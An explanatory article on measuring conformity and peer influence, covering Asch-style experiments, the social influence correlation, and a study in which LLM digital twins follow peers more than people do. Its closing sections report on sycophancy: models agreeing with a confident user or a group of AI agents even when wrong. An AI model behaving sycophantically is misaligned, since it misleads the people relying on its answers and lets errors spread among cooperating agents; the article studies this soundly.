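# Measuring conformity and peer influence in language models and in people

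## What do conformity and peer influence mean?

Conformity is a change in someone's stated answer or opinion towards that of a group. Peer influence is the effect that seeing other people's opinions has on one's own. The two usually go together, but an observer can record only the change in someone's answer and has to infer that peer influence caused it. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a political statement at 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, learns that everyone around her chose 3, and then answers 2. She has conformed, but the others may not have influenced her, because she might have settled on 2 anyway after rereading the statement.

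Social psychologists have run experiments on conformity and peer influence since the early twentieth century. More recently, computer scientists have begun running the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether the models yield to a group as people do. The participant, whose opinion the researchers measure, may therefore be a person or a model. The computer scientists take their designs and most of their vocabulary from the human experiments.

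### Why people follow, and what changes when they do

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Informational influence leads a person to take what others say as evidence about what is true. Normative influence leads a person to do what others expect, to win their approval or escape their ridicule. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* illustrates informational influence with travellers who follow the crowd from the plane to find the baggage carousel, and normative influence with people who buy shoes they can't really afford because they want a group to accept them.

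Conformity also differs in whether the person's belief changes. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) defines compliance as agreeing with the group in public while keeping one's own view, and acceptance as adopting the group's view as one's own. An employee complies if she votes for a plan because all her colleagues did, but tells her husband that evening that it will fail. She accepts the group's view if she comes home persuaded that the plan is good. Psychologists generally expect normative influence to produce compliance and informational influence to produce acceptance, though the two influences usually occur together in ordinary life.

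### Asch's line experiments

The best-known experiments on conformity are those the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). In each, a group of seven to nine male college students sat together in a classroom. The experimenter held up two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three, and each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines was the same length as the single one. The two wrong choices differed from it by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Only one student, seated near the end, was a real participant. The rest were confederates, whom the experimenter had told to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical trials.

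People who match such lines alone make errors less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. This percentage is called the conformity rate.

Participants varied widely around this average. About a quarter never followed the majority, the median participant followed it on three trials out of twelve, and a few followed it nearly every time. The British Psychological Society points out that 63.2 per cent of the answers went against the majority, and that only 5 per cent of participants always went with it. It also reports a review of 20 introductory psychology textbooks, only one of which gave the 63.2 per cent figure. Asch's experiment is evidence that a unanimous group can lead some people to contradict what they plainly see, and equally that people resist the group in most of their answers.

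Asch interviewed every participant afterwards and found that people had yielded for different reasons. Some of those who yielded most had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right, which is informational influence. Others didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results. Still others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

Researchers can separate the motives by letting participants answer in private. If nobody in the group can see the answer, there is little approval to win, so any remaining conformity should be informational. Sowden and colleagues report that in one of Asch's own experiments the conformity rate fell from 43 per cent in public to 12.5 per cent in private, still well above the 1 per cent for people under no pressure. They caution that the private figure may be too low, because a participant who writes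 while everybody else speaks may feel like an outsider and pull away from the group.

Deutsch and Gerard found a much smaller effect of privacy. Their 101 participants, students at New York University, each faced a wrong majority 24 times. Participants averaged 7.08 errors in the majority's direction when answering face to face and 5.92 when pressing buttons behind partitions. Some of the students behind partitions hadn't understood that their answers were anonymous, which probably shrank the difference. The average rose to 12.47 when the experimenters told participants behind partitions that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Seven of the fifteen participants in that condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

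### What later experiments found

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average conformity rate was 29 per cent, and rates in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Experiments that copied Asch's procedure and lines exactly averaged 25 per cent, so his own result of 37 per cent was fairly high. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put their group's goals before their own.

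They found that conformity did not differ significantly by whether the majority could learn the participant's answer, which does not fit well with the idea that people conform to gain approval. Only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so this is weak evidence against the findings of the private-answer experiments, but the normative share of conformity is less certain than textbooks tend to suggest.

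*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) is the most useful recent replication. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and seated each with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line comparisons. Participants followed the confederates on 33 per cent of those trials. The rate was 10 per cent on one of them and 47 per cent on another, so any single figure for human conformity depends heavily on which lines the experimenter draws.

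Paying other participants one Swiss franc for every correct answer lowered the rate to 25 per cent. Earlier studies of payment had conflicting results. The most instructive one that Franzen and Mader review is a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but raised it on a hard one. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense if conformity is partly informational, because a person who badly wants to be right and can't tell the answer has good reason to listen to others.

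Franzen and Mader then asked the same people five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates answered first and unanimously, giving one answer to some participants and the opposite answer to others. Asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said yes when the group said yes, and 29 per cent said yes when the group said no. Across the five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and set it beside the 33 per cent for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 is a difference between two sets of people, and some of those who said yes with the group would have said yes alone. Because nobody answered before hearing the group, the experiment can't show how many people gave up a view they held.

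### Two kinds of experiment

That difficulty led to a second experimental tradition. In a wrong-majority experiment like Asch's, nearly everyone who looks at the lines alone gets them right, so the researcher can count a wrong answer that matches the group's as following without first asking for the participant's own answer. People's political opinions differ even without peer influence, so researchers who study them ask each participant for an initial rating on a numbered scale, show the ratings of some peers, and ask for an updated rating, which may be the same as before.

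This rate-and-revise design is older than Asch's. He described early studies in which students stated their preferences and later stated them again after hearing what a majority or some experts preferred. Many shifted towards what they had heard. Asch was suspicious of how easily this worked, and wondered whether participants had changed their opinions or were only giving the answers they thought good participants should give. That worry remains, and it applies at least as much to language models, which are trained to follow instructions.

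In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) recorded the opinions of 58 people on a local political issue before and after a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. After the discussion, 38 per cent changed their minds, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against their view.

The two designs can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Following the peers is always a mistake in a wrong-majority experiment, but it may be sensible in a rate-and-revise experiment, for instance when the participant knows little about a factual statement. Peers in a rate-and-revise experiment may also disagree with each other, and participants can move part of the way towards them, so researchers need a graded measure instead of a count. A common one is the correlation between how far participants start from their peers and how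 far they then move.

Giving an initial rating may itself make people more stubborn. When Deutsch and Gerard had participants behind partitions write down their own answer before they learned the others', errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. Errors were 3.90 among participants who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped the answer away after each trial. This suggests that a person who has just written a rating on a form is harder to sway than one of Asch's students, who had not yet given an answer.

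### How a language model can take part

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. If the model gives option *i* a score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that option is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all options *j*. Suppose a model at temperature 1 chooses a rating of 3 with probability 60 per cent, 2 with 30 per cent and 4 with 10 per cent. At 1.2 the probabilities become about 56, 31 and 13 per cent. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and near zero the model picks 3 almost every time.

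In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) put 12 models through a rate-and-revise experiment that people had already taken. For each of 341 human participants on record, they told the model to be that person and gave it a persona, a short description with demographic details and scores on five standard personality traits. A model instructed this way is a digital twin of the participant. They used a temperature of 1.2 to get more varied answers.

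The first prompt asked the twin to rate a statement from 0 to 4 and give a reason. The second repeated the persona, included the twin's first rating and reason, listed the peer ratings and reasons that the real person had seen, and asked for a new rating. The earlier information had to be repeated because a model has no memory of an earlier prompt unless the next one includes it. Six of the 12 models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the other six answered directly.

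For the model, the group is a few lines of text, and nobody reacts to a dissenting answer. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a person might revise a judgment because a measuring or computing machine gave a different result, and that this influence could hardly be called normative. It may be a mistake to extend this reasoning to experiments where the model is the participant and treat all influence on it as informational. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people deferring to each other, and Proma and colleagues cite several studies in which models agreed with people even against the truth. A model could reproduce the outward pattern of seeking approval whether or not it has anything like a wish for it.

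### Why the comparison with people matters

Some researchers already use models in place of people, because models are cheap and can be shown hate speech or misinformation without harming a volunteer. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a real social network, run autonomously by a language model, that lets researchers compare how opinions change in the simulation with how they change in the real network. Errors can compound in such a simulation. If each simulated person gives way to their neighbours slightly more readily than the real person does, the simulated network may eventually agree on a question that still divides the real one.

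A digital twin could answer ordinary survey questions accurately and still misjudge how the person it models reacts to disagreement. Proma and colleagues point to a 2024 project by Park and colleagues, which used interviews to build digital twins of 1,000 people. The twins reproduced those people's answers almost as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the related point that a twin can pass at one level of comparison and fail at another.

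Conformity also matters when models read each other's answers without a human involved. A developer may have several models, or several copies of one, answer a question, read the others' replies and answer again, hoping that mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the models that were right tend to stay right. If they follow the majority regardless, an early mistake spreads through the group, and their final agreement is little better evidence than the first few answers were.

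## How is peer influence calculated from people's ratings?

The social influence correlation is the correlation between how far participants' ratings start from their peers' ratings and how far they then move. Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, an experiment on opinions about climate policy. Several of the same researchers later computed it for language models.

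### From ratings to a correlation

The gap to peers is the average rating of the peers whose answers a participant will see, minus the participant's initial rating. It is positive if the peers agree with the statement more than the participant does and negative if they agree less. The belief change is the participant's updated rating minus their initial rating.

Every participant contributes one such pair of numbers, a gap and a change, for each round of the experiment. The researcher pools the pairs from all participants and rounds and correlates the gaps with the changes. If *R*ᵢ is the initial rating in pair *i*, *R*′ᵢ the updated rating and *S*ᵢ the average of the peers' initial ratings, then

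gap *g*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ

change *c*ᵢ = *R*′ᵢ − *R*ᵢ

social influence correlation = corr(*g*, *c*)

The correlation can range from −1 to 1. It is positive if people tend to move towards their peers, negative if they tend to move away, and near zero if their movements have no consistent relation to what their peers think.

Suppose six people rate a statement from 0 to 4, and each then sees the ratings of three others.

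| Participant | Initial rating | Peers' ratings | Peers' average | Gap to peers | Updated rating | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Carla | 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| David | 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
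| Frank | 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Anna, Eva and Frank moved towards their peers, Carla moved away from hers, and Ben and David stayed where they were. The most common kind of correlation, Pearson's, turns this into a single number:

*r* = Σ(*g*ᵢ − mean *g*)(*c*ᵢ − mean *c*) / √[Σ(*g*ᵢ − mean *g*)² × Σ(*c*ᵢ − mean *c*)²]

The six gaps in the table average zero, and so do the six changes, so there is no need to subtract the means. Multiplying each person's gap by their change gives 2, 0, −1, 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 7. The squared gaps add up to 28 and the squared changes to 4. The correlation is therefore 7 / √(28 × 4) = 7 / 10.58, or about 0.66.

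The idea behind the measure, that people end up somewhere between their own opinion and their peers', is much older. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* describes the case of someone who trusts their own judgment α times as much as that of any one of *n* peers. Their own opinion then has a weight of α/(α + *n*) and each peer's a weight of 1/(α + *n*), which comes to the same thing as

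change = *n*/(α + *n*) × gap

With three peers and α = 3, people cover half the gap, as Anna did. If everyone used this rule with the same α, the correlation would be 1 whether they covered half the gap or a tenth of it. The correlation therefore measures how consistently people's changes follow their gaps. A different measure, the weight on advice, gives the fraction of the gap they cover. Real correlations are well below 1 because people trust themselves to different degrees, have to answer in whole numbers, and sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to their peers.

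People may not average their peers' opinions. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019), which explores a weighted median as an alternative, points out that under averaging, a distant opinion has more influence than a near one, so one person could keep shifting everyone else's opinions by taking an ever more extreme position. A scale with fixed ends limits this effect, but the choice between average and median still affects the gap. For example, David's peers answered 1, 1 and 4, so their average is 2, which none of them chose, while their median is 1.

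### Pearson or Spearman?

Pearson's correlation uses the size of every gap and change, while Spearman's uses only their order. To calculate Spearman's correlation, a researcher ranks the gaps and the changes separately, then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

In the example, Frank has the lowest gap, followed by Ben, David, Carla, Anna and Eva, so their gaps get ranks 1 to 6 in that order. Some of the changes are tied. Carla and Frank both changed by −1, so they share ranks 1 and 2 and each gets 1.5. Ben and David are also tied and each get 3.5, as are Anna and Eva, who each get 5.5. Pearson's formula applied to these ranks gives about 0.72, slightly more than the 0.66 from the raw numbers.

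Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can differ by much more. Suppose Carla had dropped from 2 to 0 instead of from 2 to 1. Pearson's correlation would fall from 0.66 to 0.43, because a change of −2 in the wrong direction counts heavily in the sums. Spearman's would fall only from 0.72 to 0.62, because Carla would go from sharing the lowest rank to having it alone. Spearman's correlation is therefore safer if a few participants answer erratically. It also avoids treating a two-point change as twice a one-point change, which is hard to justify on a scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This second advantage is only partial, because anyone who subtracts one rating from another has already assumed that all the steps on the scale are equal.

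Most participants in these experiments don't change their rating, so they tie at zero, and these ties limit how high both correlations can go. For example, in a large experiment, the gaps might be spread evenly from very negative to very positive. If the eighth of participants with the highest gaps moved up one point, the eighth with the lowest gaps moved down one point, and everybody else stayed put, both correlations would be about 0.76, even though nobody moved in the wrong direction. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore less weak here than it would be between two quantities that can vary freely, such as height and weight.

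The shortcut formula that many textbooks give for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a participant's two ranks, is exact only if there are no ties. In a large sample with as many ties as in the imaginary experiment, it would give about 0.21 even if the changes were unrelated to the gaps. Standard statistical software avoids this error by applying Pearson's formula to the shared ranks.

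### The climate experiment

Proma and colleagues recruited 163 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The study ran in ten batches, and everyone in a batch had to be online at the same time for about an hour. In each of five rounds, participants read a statement about spending money to mitigate climate change, rated it on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, and explained their rating in up to 400 characters. They then saw the ratings and explanations of three peers and rated the statement again. At the end of the round, they looked at six people's answers and chose three people to follow.

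The experiment had two conditions, which differed in how peers were selected. The 82 people in the similar condition began with peers who had given ratings close to their own, and in later rounds saw the people they had chosen to follow. The 81 people in the randomised condition began with three random peers. From the second round on, they saw one person they had chosen to follow and two random people they hadn't.

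Participants changed their rating about 25 per cent of the time, 23 per cent in the similar condition and 27 per cent in the randomised one, a difference that could be due to chance. Pearson's correlation between gap and change was 0.338 in the similar condition (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.43) and 0.310 in the randomised condition (0.22 to 0.40). The squared correlations are about 0.1, so the gap accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in belief change. The intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as 370 to 400 independent answers per condition would produce, but only about 80 people gave those answers, and one person's answers in different rounds are likely to be similar.

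Among the answers that did change, the correlation was about 0.62 in both conditions. This is better treated as a measure of whether people who change their answers move in their peers' direction, although Proma and colleagues take it as a stronger sign of peer influence. Leaving out everyone who kept their answer tends to raise the correlation even if nobody behaves differently. In the example with six people, dropping Ben and David raises it from 0.66 to 0.77. The lower figures are the right ones for participants in general, because people kept their answers three times out of four.

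Some details of the procedure probably reduced the measured influence. The screen displayed each participant's first rating next to the peers' answers, and participants had to click on the scale again even to keep that rating. This makes an accidental change unlikely, but it also reminds people of the answer they just committed to, and Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much less after writing down their own answers. Participants were also anonymous, so the remaining influence should have been mostly informational.

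IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing later published the study, according to the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*. The value of about 0.3 has become the usual human reference point for this measure, though it comes from one research group, which studied Americans who on average already leaned towards agreeing with the statements.

### Why it helps to pick the peers at random

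Outside the laboratory, people tend to choose friends who are like themselves. This tendency, called homophily, makes agreement between friends poor evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge they are both standing on is falling apart. Holding Joey back would help to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case.

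Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't show whether friends influence each other if unrecorded traits affect both whom people befriend and how they later behave. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his character, which is a clue to Ian's because they are friends, and Ian's character helps predict what Ian will do next. Joey's past behaviour will therefore predict Ian's future behaviour even if neither has any effect on the other, and even after Ian's own past behaviour is taken into account. So a researcher who measured real friends' opinions twice and found that the opinions had become more similar still couldn't be sure that one friend had influenced the other.

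The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the reflection problem, which arises when a researcher tries to infer from people's behaviour whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

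Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, sets the problem out in a linear model. A simplified version is

opinion = β × (group's average opinion) + γ × (personal trait)

where β is the strength of the group's influence. The trouble is that the group's average depends on the traits of its members. Take two towns, and suppose that the trait has a value of 1 for everyone in the first and 2 for everyone in the second. If β is 0.5 and γ is 1, opinions settle at 2 in the first town and 4 in the second. If β is 0 and γ is 2, so that nobody influences anybody, opinions are again 2 and 4. A survey of both towns, however large, would fit either account equally well.

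A researcher can avoid these problems by picking the peers at random. For example, a computer could take many pairs of participants who both start at 2 and randomly choose which one in each pair sees ratings averaging 3 and which sees ratings averaging 1. If those who saw the higher ratings end up higher on average, the peers' ratings must be the cause, because only chance decided who saw which.

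The climate experiment assigned peers at random only in part, since even in the randomised condition participants chose one of their three peers from the second round on. With fully random peers, a participant's initial rating should be almost unrelated to the peers' average. The correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.42 in the similar condition. Participants in the randomised condition tended to choose people with ratings like their own (homophily). They were on average about 1.5 points away from the people they followed and 2.1 points away from those they passed over. But homophily is unlikely to explain much of the social influence correlation, which was nearly as high with mostly random peers as with similar ones. Even with random peers, the correlation doesn't measure influence alone, because the initial rating is used in both subtractions and can produce a correlation by itself.

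Participants' own explanations fit the correlation rather badly. After each second rating, Proma and colleagues asked participants to pick the reason for their decision from a list. Only about half of those who had changed their rating credited their peers, 47 per cent in the similar condition and 51 per cent in the randomised one. The researchers conclude that people often don't realise that others have influenced them. That may be right, but some participants may also have changed their ratings after thinking the statement over, as they reported.

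The explanations aren't fully reliable either. In the similar condition, 84 per cent of responses included "I did not change my mind", although only 77 per cent of ratings had stayed the same. So in at least 7 per cent of responses, people changed their rating but said they hadn't changed their mind. Perhaps they saw a one-point move as a correction rather than a new opinion.

### The election experiment

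The human data for the comparison with language models come from a larger experiment. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,265 people in the weeks before and after the 2024 United States presidential election. Participants completed three rounds in groups of 10 to 28. In each round, they used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement, gave their reasons, saw three answers and rated the statement again.

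The statements were about immigration, inflation, fuel and oil, or overpopulation. Unlike opinions about climate spending, they were objectively true or false, so following one's peers can be a mistake in this experiment, as it was in Asch's. Each topic had one true statement and two false ones. For example, one false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30 per cent of all cars on American roads, and one true statement was that petrol is consistently most expensive in California and other West Coast states.

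Participants in the control group saw the answers of three peers, while those in the treatment group saw the answers of two peers and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The chatbot's instructions included whether the statement was true, and it always gave the correct rating. It argued for that rating in up to four sentences, using news articles from sources the participant was likely to trust and a style of argument suited to that person. The researchers had warned everyone that a bot might be present. Afterwards, 51 per cent of the treatment group and 22 per cent of the control group thought they had interacted with one. From the second round on, one of the human peers was someone the participant had chosen to follow, and the rest were picked at random from people they didn't follow.

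The main outcome was how far participants' ratings moved towards the truth. For example, going from 3 to 2 on a false statement counts as moving one point towards it. The treatment group moved 0.35 points on average and the control group 0.10, so the chatbot was fairly persuasive. These figures are a poor measure of how strongly human peers influenced each other, because peers can also move someone away from the truth, as when three mistaken peers talk a participant into a false statement she had correctly rejected.

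For the later comparison, Proma and colleagues therefore went back to the ratings to calculate the social influence correlation. They used the 341 participants who had rated statements on immigration or on fuel and oil. Each completed three rounds, which gives 1,023 pairs of gap and change. This time they used Spearman's correlation, and the result was about 0.32. This is close to the climate experiment's 0.338 and 0.310, but those were Pearson correlations on a longer scale, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

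Proma and colleagues don't specify whether the 341 people belonged to the control group, the treatment group or both. For anyone in the treatment group, one of the three answers used to calculate the gap came from a chatbot that was always right and had tailored its argument to the reader. If the sample includes many such people, the human figure of 0.32 partly measures how readily people follow a persuasive chatbot.

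## What happened when language models took the same test?

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 language models that repeated the election experiment had a higher social influence correlation than the people they were imitating, whose correlation was 0.32. The difference was significant for eight models. They conclude that models are more conformist than people, but the models began with different opinions from people's, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

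### How the twins took part

The 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, came from four families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. All are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Proma and colleagues ran them on a university server to keep the participants' data private. The models range in size from 1.7 billion to about 120 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training.

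The personality scores in each twin's persona came from a ten-question test that the matched person had taken. Each of the 341 twins went through three rounds, so every model could supply 1,023 pairs of gap and change, the same number as the people. The researchers started the twins afresh in every round, whereas people could remember their earlier rounds. They did this because smaller models can't handle very long prompts, and because a mistake in one round would otherwise have carried over into the next.

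Each participant had rated three statements on a single topic, so the comparison, which covers two topics, includes only six statements. Four were false, including the claim that New York City had been putting up illegal immigrants in luxury hotels. One of the two true statements was that in January 2023 the United States began accepting people every month from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela under a humanitarian programme.

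In the second prompt, the researchers described the twin's first rating as its current belief and the peers as its "neighbors". The twin had to consider its persona and the peers' opinions, rate the statement again, and explain its update in a sentence or two.

This wording may have encouraged the twins to change their minds. It explicitly told them to take their neighbours into account, and asking them to explain an update suggests that they should make one. The people in the election experiment chose their reasons from a list that included "I did not change my mind", and Proma and colleagues found that they picked it more than half the time. A fairer prompt would have given the twins the same option. The 2026 comparison has results for only one wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between models and people is due to the prompt.

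### The correlations

The table lists the models from the highest correlation to the lowest. The human value varies slightly from row to row because the researchers dropped the matched person's answer whenever a model gave no usable one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true correlations were equal.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Model's correlation | People's correlation | p-value |
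|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.55 | 0.34 | < 0.0001 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Yes | 0.53 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.50 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 0.49 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 0.49 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
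| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | −0.02 | 0.33 | < 0.0001 |

Qwen3 4B was the exception. Its changes had almost no correlation with its neighbours' opinions, although the next smaller and next larger Qwen models both had higher correlations than people did. Proma and colleagues don't explain this.

Qwen3 4B also accounts for most of the difference between reasoning models and the rest. The six reasoning models average 0.37 and the other six 0.47, but without Qwen3 4B the reasoning models average 0.45. The averages are therefore weak evidence that writing out intermediate steps makes a model less ready to follow others.

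### Testing the difference

The p-values come from Fisher's r-to-z test. Correlations are awkward to compare directly because they can't exceed 1, so chance moves a correlation near 1 much less than it moves one near 0. The test first converts each correlation *r* to a quantity without that ceiling:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. In a sample of *n* pairs, the standard error of *z*, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 1/√(*n* − 3) whatever the correlation. For two independent samples of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √[2/(*n* − 3)].

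For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation was 0.4948, against 0.3215 for people. With 1,023 pairs on each side, the calculation is:

model: *z* = ½ ln(1.4948 / 0.5052) = 0.542

people: *z* = ½ ln(1.3215 / 0.6785) = 0.333

standard error of the difference = √(2 / 1,020) = 0.0443

test statistic = (0.542 − 0.333) / 0.0443 = 4.72

By convention, a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, as Preacher (2002) explains in *Calculation for the test of the difference between two independent correlation coefficients*. If the true correlations were equal, a statistic as extreme as 4.72 would turn up about twice in a million comparisons. For Gemma 3 27B, whose correlation was 0.3447, the same calculation gives only 0.59. (The published p-values fit a sample of about 990 pairs slightly better than 1,023, but this makes no difference to which results are significant.)

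Fisher's test assumes that the two samples are independent, but here they are dependent because each twin saw the same neighbours as its human counterpart. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) explain in *cocor*, a paper introducing software for comparing correlations, that dependent samples need other tests. The violation probably matters little, because this kind of dependence usually makes Fisher's test slightly too cautious, and the twins' changes were so weakly related to people's that the effect should be small.

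Repeated answers are a bigger problem. Each person contributed three pairs, and so did each twin, always with the same persona. If the three rounds are similar, the 1,023 pairs contain less information than the test assumes. In the worst case, a person's three rounds would contain no more information than one, and the effective sample size would be 341. The statistic for Gemma 3 4B would then drop to 2.72, which is still significant. Six of the eight significantly higher models would still pass the test, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B would fall just short. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the overall pattern, although the test can't show whether the pattern would also appear with other statements or another prompt.

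### The twins began with different opinions

The digital twins' initial ratings mostly didn't match those of the people they were meant to imitate. People's initial ratings averaged 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The models' averages ranged from 0.86 for Qwen3 4B to 3.10 for Gemma 3 4B. The non-reasoning models tended to agree with the statements more than people did, averaging 2.55, while the reasoning models agreed much less, averaging 1.45. The spread of ratings also differed, with the models' standard deviations ranging from 0.93 to 1.74.

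Proma and colleagues also compared the full distributions of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two random halves of the human sample was 0.06, while the distance between models and people ranged from 0.28 to 1.40. In a separate test, the ratings of 10 of the 12 models differed significantly from people's. The exceptions were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

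The researchers suggest that reasoning models gave low ratings because they recognised the false statements. The ratings from gpt-oss 20B fit this explanation well, with an average of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 1.74. A perfect fact-checker would answer 0 to the false statements and 4 to the true ones. Because the test had two false statements for every true one, those ratings would average 1.33, with a standard deviation of 1.89. The model seems to have mostly rated the statements by whether it thought they were true, when its task was to guess what a particular American believed.

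The match was no better for individuals. Llama 3.3 70B did best, but the correlation between its twins' initial ratings and those of the matched people was only 0.31.

Models changed their ratings more than people did on average, and the twins' belief changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they were matched to. The correlation was weak partly because the twins started from the wrong ratings. Suppose a man starts at 3, his twin starts at 1, and both see neighbours who average 2. If both conform, he moves down and his twin moves up. A model could therefore match the human social influence correlation exactly and still fail to predict what any given person will do.

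Differences in the initial ratings also complicate the main comparison. The gap and the change are both calculated from the initial rating, so it affects their correlation even when there is no peer influence.

### Larger models

Proma and colleagues stress that larger models weren't necessarily closer to people. This is true of the initial ratings. For example, gpt-oss 120B was slightly further from the human distribution than gpt-oss 20B.

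For the social influence correlation, though, the paper's own figures suggest that size may matter. The larger model was closer to people in the Gemma and gpt-oss pairs, and very slightly closer in the Llama 3 pair. Across all 12 models, the five with more than 20 billion parameters differed from the human correlation by 0.10 on average, and the other seven by 0.19. Twelve models from four families is a small sample, but these results don't support the view that size is irrelevant.

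A second experiment with matched twins found something similar. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. They then had language models predict each person's final rating. Within a model family, larger models made smaller errors, but between families, neither size nor release date reliably predicted how accurate a model was.

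### Choosing whom to follow

In the last stage of each round, twins chose which peers to follow, as people had. The average rating of the peers they chose correlated highly with that of the peers the matched people chose. However, seven of the nine models that could complete this stage showed less homophily than people, choosing peers whose ratings were further from their own initial ratings. One of the other two, Llama 3 8B, showed significantly more homophily than people.

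### Is sycophancy the explanation?

Proma and colleagues connect the higher correlations with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people too readily, even when those people are wrong. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models to produce answers people rate highly, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

This explanation has some direct support. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models exam questions under two kinds of pressure. In one, a user confidently asserted a wrong answer, and in the other, three other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer. Models that gave in to the user more often tended to give in to the group more often. The relationship accounted for 31 per cent of the variation between models, a moderate share. It might simply reflect uncertainty,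 since a model that is unsure of its answers will yield more easily to anyone.

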